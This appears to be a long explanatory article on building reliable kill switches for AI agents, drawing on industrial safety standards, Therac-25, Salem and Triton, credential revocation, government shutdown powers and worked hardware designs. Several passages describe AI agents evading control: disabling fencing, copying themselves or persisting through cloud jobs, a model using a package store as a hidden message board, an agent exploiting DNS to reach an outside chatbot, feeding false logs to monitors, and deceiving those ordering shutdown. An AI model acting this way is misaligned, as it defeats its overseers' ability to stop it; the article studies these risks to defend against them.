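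An agent with root on one member therefore has the same powers over the cluster's fencing devices as a credentialed agent. It could switch off healthy servers. The quorum rule wouldn't prevent this, because Pacemaker doesn't apply the rule to fencing that an administrator starts by hand. An agent running on two servers could use one to switch the other back on. An agent could also disable a fencing device for the whole cluster, even without hostile intent. For example, an agent asked to find out why a server keeps restarting might turn off fencing because that stops the restarts.

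The simplest remedy is to keep the agent's host out of any cluster. If the host must be in one, the owner can move the credentials to a controller outside the cluster, such as a small computer on the management network that no member can log in to. The owner should then change the passwords, since the agent may have copied them. When a server fails, the other members send the controller a request to switch it off. The controller does so, checks that the server is off and reports back.

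The controller should accept only requests to switch off a member or report its state, and limit how many members it switches off in a short time. Like a microcontroller wired to a power button, it should have no command for switching a server on. Pacemaker can work with this restriction because it sends "off" to any device that has no restart command. An agent could still cause a healthy server to be switched off, whether by mistake or on purpose. The operator needs a separate login to the controller so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the cluster's software.

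Some clusters already rely on a machine outside the group. SUSE's *Configuring QDevice and QNetd in an Existing High Availability Cluster* describes an arbitrator on a separate server, preferably reached over a different network, that helps decide which part of a divided cluster has a quorum. An outside fencing controller would go further by switching servers off, which the arbitrator doesn't do. It would also add a point of failure. If the controller broke down, the cluster couldn't confirm that a failed server was off, and the takeover would wait until someone went to check.

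## What industrial safety systems show

Industrial machines can crush, burn or poison people, so engineers have developed strict rules for stopping them. Many of these rules also suit a computer that runs an AI agent. They account for broken parts and human mistakes, but give less protection against software that deliberately interferes with the stop, as an attack on a petrochemical plant showed in 2017.

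### The emergency stop

The red button on a factory machine has to meet an international standard, ISO 13850. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) contains these requirements:

- A single human action, such as pressing the button, starts the stop.
- The stop works at all times and overrides everything else the machine is doing, without impairing other protection such as the release of trapped people.
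- The machine stays stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and no start command works before then.
- Resetting the button doesn't start the machine.
- Nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) doesn't meet the rules on resetting, because anyone with its password can start the server again over the network. A button that locks mechanically when pressed meets them if it cuts the coil current of a contactor that also needs a separate start button.

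The rule about consequences is harder to satisfy with a computer, because cutting its power can lose data. ISO also requires each button to have a defined span of control, meaning the machinery it stops, that people can identify. The span normally covers the whole machine, but it can be different if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production. An owner can follow both rules by fitting a button that stops only the agent's machine and keeping good backups, so that pressing it loses little data.

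ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, likewise recommends safe design or guards as the main protection against medium and higher risks. The same principle for an agent means limiting its access before fitting a kill switch. Withholding permission to delete email would have prevented the deletions in Yue's inbox, while a better stop button could only have ended them sooner.

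### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power. The table combines the definitions quoted by JVL, a motor manufacturer, with the effects on a robot arm described in Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a computer.

| Category | Power | Robot arm | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
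| 0 | Goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Cutting the mains |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm stops along its programmed path, then loses power | An orderly shutdown followed by a power cut |
| 2 | Stays on after the stop | The arm stops under control and remains powered | Pausing the agent program while the host keeps running |

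According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Pausing the agent program would not qualify, because the host would still have power and could resume the work.

If a Category 1 stop cuts the power only after the machine signals that it has stopped, a faulty machine may never send the signal and the power may stay on. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes a motor circuit that avoids this. When someone presses the emergency stop, a programmable controller signals the motor to slow down. The button also cuts the supply to a separate relay, which a capacitor keeps closed for a short, fixed time. When the relay opens, the motor can no longer produce driving force, even if the controller has failed. The countdown in a computer's two-stage stop serves the same purpose.

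### Machines that fall without power

Cutting the power can itself be dangerous. OSHA warns that a robot arm can drop on a worker if a leak lowers its hydraulic pressure. A raised load can fall too, so Hauke and colleagues advise designers to plan separately for what happens when power is available and when it isn't.

Walking robots are an extreme case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work area in which the emergency stop leaves a two-legged robot's power on, because the robot would fall without it. The safety system orders the robot to halt and keep its balance. A watchdog triggers the same standstill if communication fails. The paper tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop, but a firm classification would require testing how the robot stops internally and whether its power ever goes off.

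A standing halt depends on the robot's balancing software. If an agent can alter that software, the stop has the same flaw as the button on Palisade's robot dog. One remedy is to run the agent on a separate computer that the owner can switch off at once, and leave balancing to a controller that the agent can't reprogram. The controller must then halt the robot when the agent's commands stop.

Standards for self-balancing robots are incomplete. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. ISO's *Robotics*, a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, is still a committee draft.

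### Two channels that check each other

Because a single contactor can weld shut unnoticed, factory machines often have two complete stop circuits, called channels, and a device that checks them. In one design described by Hauke and colleagues, a stop and restart work like this:

1. Pressing the button forces two contacts apart, each in its own circuit.
2. A safety module, a device built for this purpose, detects that the circuits have opened.
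3. The module cuts the current to the coils of two contactors in series with the motor. Either can stop the motor alone.
4. Someone resets the button and presses a separate start switch.
5. Before allowing the start, the module checks a small monitoring contact on each contactor.

The monitoring contact is mechanically linked to the contacts that carry the motor's current. If one of those contacts welds shut, the monitoring contact can't return to its resting position, and the module blocks a restart. The first weld doesn't prevent the stop, and the operator finds out about it before a second can occur. If a damaged cable bypasses one of the button's contacts, the module can detect that the two circuits are in different states.

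Hauke and colleagues calculate that this arrangement would fail dangerously 8.8 times in 100 million hours, or about once in 1,300 years. They assume about two starts a month, each of which tests the contactors, and at least one press of every emergency button a year. A computer that runs an agent continuously may go a year without a restart, so its contactors would go untested for that long.

Another design uses one contactor and a backup circuit breaker. If the contactor fails to open, a monitoring device trips the breaker. The breaker needs regular manual tests, since it may otherwise never operate.

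### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of replacing separate hardware with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software in the Therac-6 and Therac-20 only made a hand-operated machine more convenient to use. Software completely controlled the later Therac-25, and its designers removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operations. The same software then had to run the machine and detect its own errors.

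The Therac-20's interlocks may have hidden flaws in its software. A blog post, *The Therac-25 is a computerized device that delivers radiation treatment* (2012), reports that the Therac-20's software had the same flaws as the Therac-25's, but that its interlocks mechanically prevented overdoses. If so, the Therac-20's good record was not evidence that its software was safe. Similarly, if an agent has never caused damage inside a sandbox, that may show only that the sandbox works.

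In February 1987 the manufacturer, AECL, announced changes that included a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safeguard against many kinds of hardware failure and software error. Such a circuit works even if nobody has found the error. Correcting the code would not be enough to prevent most computer-related accidents, which Leveson and Turner attribute to faulty requirements, such as a situation the designers forgot to cover.

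Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information about the software's development is available. Thirty years later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use.

### Safety systems in chemical plants

Chemical plants use a safety instrumented system to keep protection separate from ordinary control. The system consists of sensors, a logic solver and final control elements such as valves, according to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. When plant conditions exceed set limits, it brings the process to a safe state without waiting for an operator.

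Consider a tank in which pressure can build up. An ordinary controller reads a pressure sensor and adjusts a valve to keep the pressure steady. The safety system works alongside it:

1. A second sensor measures the pressure.
2. The logic solver, often a dedicated computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit.
3. If the pressure is too high, the logic solver cuts the current to a second valve. A spring closes that valve and stops the flow into the tank.

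If a tank's ordinary level sensor sticks at a low reading, the ordinary controller may keep filling the tank, but a safety system with its own sensor can still stop the filling. If both systems used the same sensor, one fault would disable both.

The IEC 61508 standard gives general rules for electronic safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies them to process plants. Hauke and colleagues describe a similar principle for machines: where complete separation is impractical, ordinary software must not be able to overwrite the values or outputs that the safety function uses.

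An owner could build a simple version of an industrial safety system for an agent. A router outside the host could count outgoing emails, and a separate controller could cut the host's power if the count exceeds a limit. This setup is much simpler than NVIDIA's Sentry, but it covers only harms that a device outside the host can measure.

### The probability that a stop fails

A safety valve can stick without anyone noticing, because it rarely has to move. IEC 61508 therefore uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function won't work when needed. PFD depends on how often dangerous faults occur and how long they stay hidden.

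Let λ be the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. A fault can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval before a test finds it, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. For one channel, ignoring the time needed for repairs:

PFD = λ*T* / 2

Suppose a stop circuit fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, and the owner tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The average probability that it won't work when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is about one emergency in 230.

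A second channel helps less than it might seem to, because some causes disable both channels at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Examples are a shared power supply, a bad batch of parts and the same maintenance mistake made twice. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for two channels, either of which can stop the machine. If repairs are quick and only tests reveal faults, it simplifies to:

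PFD = ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

Here β is the fraction of failures that affect both channels. The first term covers separate faults in both channels between tests, and the second covers shared causes. With a β of 5% and a yearly test, the terms are about 0.000023 and 0.000219, so shared causes account for about 90% of the 0.00024 total. The table applies the formulas to yearly and monthly tests.

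| Arrangement | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.00037 |
| Two channels, 5% shared causes | 0.00024 | 0.000018 |
| Two channels, no shared causes | 0.000026 | 0.0000002 |

One channel tested monthly is almost as reliable as two channels tested yearly, and costs much less to build. Adding a third channel of the same kind to the pair tested yearly would barely improve reliability, because a shared fault could still disable all three. Giving the channels different parts, power supplies and networks would help more.

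A test counts in this calculation only if it covers the whole stop path. Checking that a BMC accepts a login doesn't show that it can switch off the server. Testing can also prevent some faults. Hauke and colleagues explain that the seals in a rarely used air valve can swell, and that fine dirt can settle in a hydraulic valve and make it stick. They recommend operating such valves regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

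### Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the same kind of fault disabled two breakers at once. The breakers supplied power to the mechanisms that held the reactor's control rods in place, and opening either one would let the rods drop into the reactor and shut it down. The automatic protection system was designed to open the breakers by cutting the current to a coil in each, an arrangement called de-energise to trip.

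On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator at a nuclear plant fell too low, and the system signalled the breakers to open. Both breakers failed to open, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigators focused on why the operators had intervened and did not notice that both breakers had failed. The plant restarted, and both breakers failed again on 25 February. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds after the signal, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

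The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) traces the second failure to stuck attachments, which should have opened the breakers when the current stopped. One breaker had failed the same way twice before. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, workers had also used an unapproved lubricant, which may have contributed.

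The manual shutdown worked because it sent current to a different coil, which opened the breakers without the stuck attachments. Cutting the original coil's current had not been enough, as with a welded contactor. NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* reports that after the incident, the plant changed the automatic system to also send current to the coil used in the manual shutdown. The plant's owner also proposed testing each breaker's original coil every 31 days, according to Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*.

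According to NRC records, W. Kerr asked the task force studying the incident how a different shutdown system would solve a problem that the task force attributed to poor maintenance and management. The objection is reasonable, since staff who neglect one mechanism may neglect another. But two different mechanisms are less likely to stick for the same reason, and the manual shutdown had just shown the benefit.

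An owner could repeat the mistake of 22 February by pulling the plug after a BMC command fails and never finding out why it failed. Even if pulling the plug stops the agent, the failed command is a reason to investigate that stop path before the agent runs again.

### Random faults and deliberate interference

The PFD formula assumes that parts fail at random and at a steady rate. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes the measure as mainly suited to hardware. Hauke and colleagues contrast random faults with systematic failures, which can be removed only by changing, for example, the design, manufacturing or operating procedures. A surge in a shared power supply, for instance, could disable two ordinary controllers at once. Hauke and colleagues warn that a low failure probability is worthless if the designers have overlooked something fundamental.

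An agent that interferes with a stop path could choose when to disable it, such as just after a test or just before an action that the operator would want to stop. A monthly test would then give little assurance. If two channels share a password, an agent that steals it can disable both, however reliable their parts are. No meaningful value of λ describes this risk, so an owner should use the formula to assess faults and the four questions about independence to assess interference by an agent.

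Tests are still useful for detecting accidental changes by an agent. For example, an agent might turn off a BMC's remote access while repairing a network problem, and the next test would reveal it.

### Triton

In June and August 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI. These controllers were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* reports that the intruders reached them through the company's office and plant networks. The US government attributes Triton to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

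The attack failed, and the safety system shut the plant down safely, according to OT Security Notes (2026). A US government analysis quoted by SecurityWeek warned that people could be hurt if intruders degraded a plant's ordinary controls and its safety system at the same time. A separate safety computer gives much less protection if the same intruder can reach both it and the ordinary controls.

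The first remedy is to isolate the safety network from other networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *AL17-015* (2017) recommends this, along with strict limits on laptops that also connect elsewhere. USB drives need checking too, since they can carry malicious software into the isolated network.

The second remedy is a physical key switch. The plant's controllers had a switch with a "program" position for making changes. Their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advised customers not to leave it there when they weren't configuring the controller. The Canadian agency recommends showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and removing the key and storing it securely. CISA (2026) similarly advises owners of Rockwell Automation industrial controllers to set the physical switch to "run".

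The small controller that cuts power to an agent's host can have the same protection. Its owner can choose one that accepts new firmware only while someone holds down a button or connects two pins on the board. An agent with every password still couldn't reprogram it remotely. This works only if the hardware itself blocks the change. If the button or pins only send a signal to the controller's firmware, a flaw in that firmware could let an intruder bypass them.

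## What keeps running after the machine is off

A kill switch stops only the machine it is wired to, even if no intruder can reprogram it. By the time the owner uses it, an agent may have work under way on other computers, passwords to online accounts, and payments on their way to a bank. This can happen without the agent trying to escape. For example, an agent asked for a report every morning might reasonably set up a daily job in a cloud service, which will run whether or not the owner's machine is on.

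### Copies, restarts and subordinate agents

To run an agent, a second computer needs the agent program, the saved sessions and access to a model. It can download the program from the internet, and the sessions are usually small files. If the model is remote, the computer also needs only the access key. A local model is much larger, and sending a 20-gigabyte file over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second takes about 27 minutes, so unplugging the network can interrupt the transfer. But if the model is open-weight, the second computer can download it from a public site, and the host has to send very little.

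Companies often run programs under orchestration software, which keeps a chosen number of copies running across a group of machines. If a machine stops responding, the software starts replacements elsewhere. Kubernetes, the best-known example, by default waits about five minutes before replacing most of the programs that were running on the machine. Cutting the power to one server would then restart the agent on another machine instead of stopping it. The same can happen in a server cluster when another server takes over after fencing. To prevent a restart, the owner has to set the number of copies to zero, or turn off the takeover, before the replacement starts.

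A job scheduled in a cloud service runs on the provider's machines and often has its own stored password. Disabling the schedule prevents future runs but may not end one already in progress, so the owner should cancel that run separately.

An agent may also split a large task among subordinate agents. Those on the same host stop with it, but those on other machines can finish their work and may start new agents. They may also have connections that the operator doesn't know about. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, a model wrote files to a service that stores software packages and used them as a message board between agents that the company had meant to keep apart. Files like these remain after the machine that wrote them is off, and another agent may still act on them.

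### Passwords and access tokens

Online services accept passwords and tokens from any computer. A token is a code that a service issues after a login so that a program doesn't have to send the password each time. Changing the password doesn't always cancel the tokens, and many services handle programs' access keys separately from both.

Some access tokens contain their own expiry time and a signature, which the service checks without consulting a central list. Such a token can keep working until it expires, often an hour later, even after the owner has revoked the agent's access. Many programs also hold a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. The owner has to revoke the refresh token too, usually by removing the program from the account's list of connected applications.

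The order matters because some accounts can restore access to others. An agent that can read the owner's email can reset passwords elsewhere, and one with a cloud administrator account can create new users and keys. The owner should start with those accounts, from a computer the agent has never had access to.

An owner's list of passwords may be incomplete. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts that their operators didn't know about. Most services can list active sessions, keys and connected applications, and these lists are better evidence than anything stored on the agent's host. They won't reveal an account that the agent opened at a service the owner has never used, but payment records and confirmation emails may.

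### When the model runs in the cloud

If the model is remote, the owner can cut the power to the host or revoke the key that gives the agent program access to the model, but neither stops everything.

| Action | What remains on the owner's side | What remains on the provider's side |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the host's power | Files, saved sessions and keys on the disk | The model, any reply in progress, long jobs on the provider's servers, and stored logs |
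| Revoking the model key | The agent program, scripts it has started, and any other model it can use | The model, stored logs, and possibly jobs that began before the key was revoked |

After a power cut, the provider's computers may finish the current reply, but nothing on the host can act on it. Some providers also run tools, such as web searches or small programs, on their own servers, and these can continue for a while after the host is off. Revoking the key doesn't stop scripts already running on the host, and neither does cutting the network. Some agent programs also switch to a second model when the first stops responding. An owner who wants to end the activity should both cut the power and revoke the key.

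### The order of the steps

For an agent that may be resisting, a sensible order is:

1. Cut the host's power and check with a second device that it is off.
2. Set the number of copies to zero in any orchestration software. If the owner is already logged in, this can come first.
3. Revoke passwords, tokens and keys, starting with email and administrator accounts.
4. Disable scheduled jobs and cancel any that are running.
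5. Stop subordinate agents on other machines, and close the shared folders and message queues that supply them with work.
6. Search for copies in cloud bills, lists of rented machines and the router's logs.
7. Cancel scheduled emails and pending payments, and warn anyone who received a harmful message.

The owner revokes credentials before searching for other copies of the agent because this also restricts copies that haven't been found. A copy without a valid key can't use a remote model or open the owner's email, though one with its own local model can keep running. The model provider's usage records can help with the search, because a request made with the agent's key after the host was turned off means that another machine has the key.

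The last step should come earlier if the agent has been spending money. A bank can sometimes stop a pending transfer, but a confirmed cryptocurrency payment is normally final. Freezing the agent's card by phone takes a few minutes, and someone else can do it while the owner deals with the machine.

### Evidence lost with the memory

A power cut erases the list of running programs, their open network connections, and any program that existed only in memory. It also erases anything the agent had not yet saved to its session files. With a local model, that can include the text the model was working on, which may be the best record of why it acted as it did. Many Linux systems keep the folder for temporary files in memory, so its contents are lost too. If the disk is encrypted, the power cut also erases the decryption key from memory, and investigators then need the owner's password to read the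 disk.

An owner can save some of this evidence by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The software that controls the virtual machine can pause it and save its entire memory to a file. That file is trustworthy only if the agent has not escaped into the real machine. Without a virtual machine, the owner can disconnect the network and copy the memory with a program on the host, but an agent with root could interfere with that program. If the agent is destroying local data, the owner should still cut the power first. Records on the router, the power meter and the provider's servers survive in either case.

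### The Brown University ladder

Tracing copies and cancelling accounts is feasible for one owner. It is much harder for a government that has to stop a system it doesn't own. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere examined whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Their paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs:

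| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
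| 4 | Shutting down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre operator | One missed connection is enough to leave a route open, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

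Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

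The case shows why the rungs can fail together. False logs defeat the monitoring and delay every later response, so adding rungs that rely on the same logs would help little. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown.

On-site backup power further weakens the sixth rung. It kept data centres running in the two events that Colgan and colleagues cite. Large data centres typically use batteries until their generators start, and many store enough fuel for a day or more. A utility that disconnects such a site still needs the operator to turn off the backup supply, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the servers without the utility's help. If the operator refuses, a grid cut may do nothing until the fuel runs out. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut a weak backstop at best and expect the realistic route to be through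 the courts.

Their analysis also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They note that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can do so faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In symbols, if an agent needs *m* seconds to move, a power cut can contain it only if

*m* > *d* + *o* + *c*

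where *d* is the time needed to detect the problem, *o* the time to decide and give the order, and *c* the time to cut the power. For an owner standing beside a desktop, *c* is a few seconds and *o* perhaps a minute, so *d* matters most. For a government that needs a court order, *o* could be days. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

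### OpenAI's halt system

An AI company that runs its own models can act much faster than a court. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's protections from training to public release, including a central system for stopping models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

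日本時事新聞 reports that the halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Before a model produces output, the infrastructure checks whether the job has permission. It stores the answer briefly to avoid repeated checks, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, model output stops, much as a de-energise-to-trip circuit stops a machine when a wire breaks.

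An agent that takes two actions a second can take 70 in 35 seconds. Human decisions can take far longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a fault in OpenAI's domain name system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, enough time for 18,000 actions at the same rate. If most of the delay came from deciding what to do, a faster halt system would have made little difference. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

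Control Room stops the model's output but, unlike a hardware stop, leaves the servers on, so a program that the model has already started may keep running. Leaving them on lets staff stop one job spread over many machines without disturbing other jobs, and investigators can still examine the contents of memory. The main weakness is that Control Room is software on OpenAI's own infrastructure. An agent that gained control of that infrastructure might be able to alter Control Room, so the company would still need a way to cut the power. Control Room covers only research, so a customer who runs an agent at home with an OpenAI model has to revoke the access key instead.

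### Proposed and existing laws

Most of the legal proposals concern companies like OpenAI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It doesn't specify how, so a software stop could satisfy it.

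The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended behavior that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, so the government would not always have to wait for serious harm. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would then verify this separately. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

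The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems to others through an online service, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. It exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It therefore wouldn't require a home user or a small business to fit a kill switch. An order could still affect them if their agents relied on a covered company's model, but it wouldn't stop open-weight models they had already downloaded. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported on 15 September that the bill was still in committee. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes related bills before Congress, including one that would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

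California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revives parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but doesn't yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Newsom named four advisers five days later. They are studying proposals that would make companies develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and accept independent inspectors (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). None of these proposals is aimed at privately owned machines.

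Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is already law and can apply to locally hosted agents. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use has to comply even if the agent runs on its own server, but purely personal use is exempt. The article doesn't require separate hardware, so a stop button in the agent's own software might be enough. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A company should therefore check which date now applies to its system.

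### Should governments be able to order a stop?

Companies may be reluctant to stop a profitable system. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that the incentives don't favor using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown harms a company's operations and competitive position. An outside authority doesn't face those harms. Lieu argues that the need is already urgent because advanced models have broken into other companies' systems without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Legal authority would also settle in advance who may order a shutdown, which could save hours in an emergency.

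Opponents can point to the damage a mistaken order would do. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption, and McEachran advises companies to prepare for the sudden loss of a model they depend on. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that officials might also have to decide before they have all the facts. The channel for government orders would also be a target, since a forged order could shut down services that hospitals or utilities use. The House bill addresses part of this by asking officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

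Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This seems to be the most serious practical problem. An order could work within minutes at a company that controls its servers and has a tested halt system, but it would achieve little against copies on unknown machines. Vermeer calls a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do".

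The case for government authority is therefore strongest for large providers, as long as the law also requires tested stop mechanisms and a quick way to correct mistakes. The owner of a machine in a home or office can nearly always act sooner than an official. But if the agent uses a remote model, the owner should plan for the provider to cut it off without notice in the middle of a task. The owner can see what state the agent leaves its work in by revoking its API key during a harmless test task.

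## A worked design for a desktop machine and a rack

No single switch covers every fault and every kind of agent, so a complete stop path combines several. The two designs here are untested illustrations, one for a desktop computer that runs an agent at home and one for a rack of servers. Both assume that the owner has limited what the agent can access and keeps backups out of its reach. Mains wiring can kill someone or start a fire, so a qualified electrician should choose and install the contactor, fuses and breakers.

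### The home design

The computer, its monitor and any powered USB hub plug into one power strip. A contactor (a heavy-duty relay) connects the strip to the mains only while its coil has current. That current has to pass through three parts in a row:

- a red stop button that locks when someone presses it
- a small relay that a microcontroller keeps closed while valid permissions arrive
- a key-operated start switch, which one of the contactor's own contacts bypasses once the contactor has closed

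*TeSys D contactor* (2026), a Schneider Electric datasheet, describes a suitable model. The contactor can switch on into a current of 250 amps, which should leave room for a desktop's startup surge. Its 24-volt coil releases only when the voltage falls to between 2.4 and 7.2 volts, so the button and relay must break the circuit completely. It also has two auxiliary contacts: one can bypass the start switch, and the other, a mirror contact, can show whether the main contacts have opened. The mirror contact needs at least 17 volts, more than a microcontroller's pins supply, so the electrician should run it from the coil's supply and pass the signal to the microcontroller through an optocoupler.

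The supervisor is an old laptop with a direct cable to the microcontroller. It accepts no remote logins, and its password and signing key are never on the agent's computer. Every 15 seconds it signs a permission that lasts 60 seconds, but only if the owner has touched a hardware key in the past four hours and the router's count of outgoing connections is below a limit. The owner can extend the four-hour window to let the agent work overnight, but nobody will be watching it then.

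The microcontroller could freeze with its relay closed, so it needs a watchdog timer that resets it and opens the relay. The red button works even if this fails. A stop then goes like this:

1. The owner notices a problem, or the router's count passes its limit.
2. The owner presses the red button, or the supervisor stops signing.
3. The coil loses its current, either at once or when the last permission expires.
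4. The contactor opens, which takes 25 milliseconds, plus or minus 20%.
5. The computer runs briefly on the energy stored in its power supply. Intel's *Desktop ATX Power Supply Design Guide* recommends at least 17 milliseconds at 80% load.
6. The mirror contact closes and the microcontroller lights a green lamp. A plug-in power meter between the wall and the contactor reads zero.
7. The owner removes the key from the start switch and leaves the computer off until someone has inspected its disk.

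Intel also requires a PC's power supply to recover by itself after a mains failure, so the supply won't keep the computer off. The contactor will keep it off as long as the coil supply shares the computer's wall socket and loses power at the same time. The owner should still set the firmware to stay off after a power failure, in case a brief dip in voltage restarts the computer without releasing the contactor.

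### The rack design

Each server has two power supplies, connected to separate switched power distribution units (PDUs). A control computer on the management network holds the logins for the PDUs and a limited login for each server's baseboard management controller (BMC). Each BMC rejects commands from the server it manages. A hand-operated breaker beside the rack cuts both power feeds with one handle. The breaker sits between the backup supply and the servers, because the backup power that Colgan and colleagues describe would otherwise keep the servers running.

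1. The operator decides to stop the agent, and a colleague immediately starts walking to the breaker.
2. The control computer sends *ForceOff* to every BMC in the rack.
3. It allows 20 seconds for the BMCs to report that the servers are off and for the PDUs to measure only standby current.
4. If either check fails, it orders both PDUs to turn off the servers' outlets. If both pass, the operator turns the outlets off anyway after copying the BMCs' logs, so that nobody can restart the servers through the BMCs.
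5. The control computer checks that the current at every outlet is zero.
6. If any outlet still supplies current, or a PDU doesn't answer, the colleague opens the breaker.
7. The colleague confirms that the PDUs' displays are dark, the fans have stopped and a meter on each feed reads zero, then padlocks the breaker open.

PDU settings can delay the power cutoff. According to APC's *NetShelter Switched Rack PDUs*, users can group outlets and choose the order in which devices lose power. Grouping lets one command turn off several outlets, but the owner should remove any delay between them.

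A broken PDU probably leaves the servers on if it has latching relays, which Vertiv, for example, uses to save power. One fault in the control computer or the management network can also block both the BMCs and the PDUs, but the breaker uses neither the computer nor the network.

### The time budget

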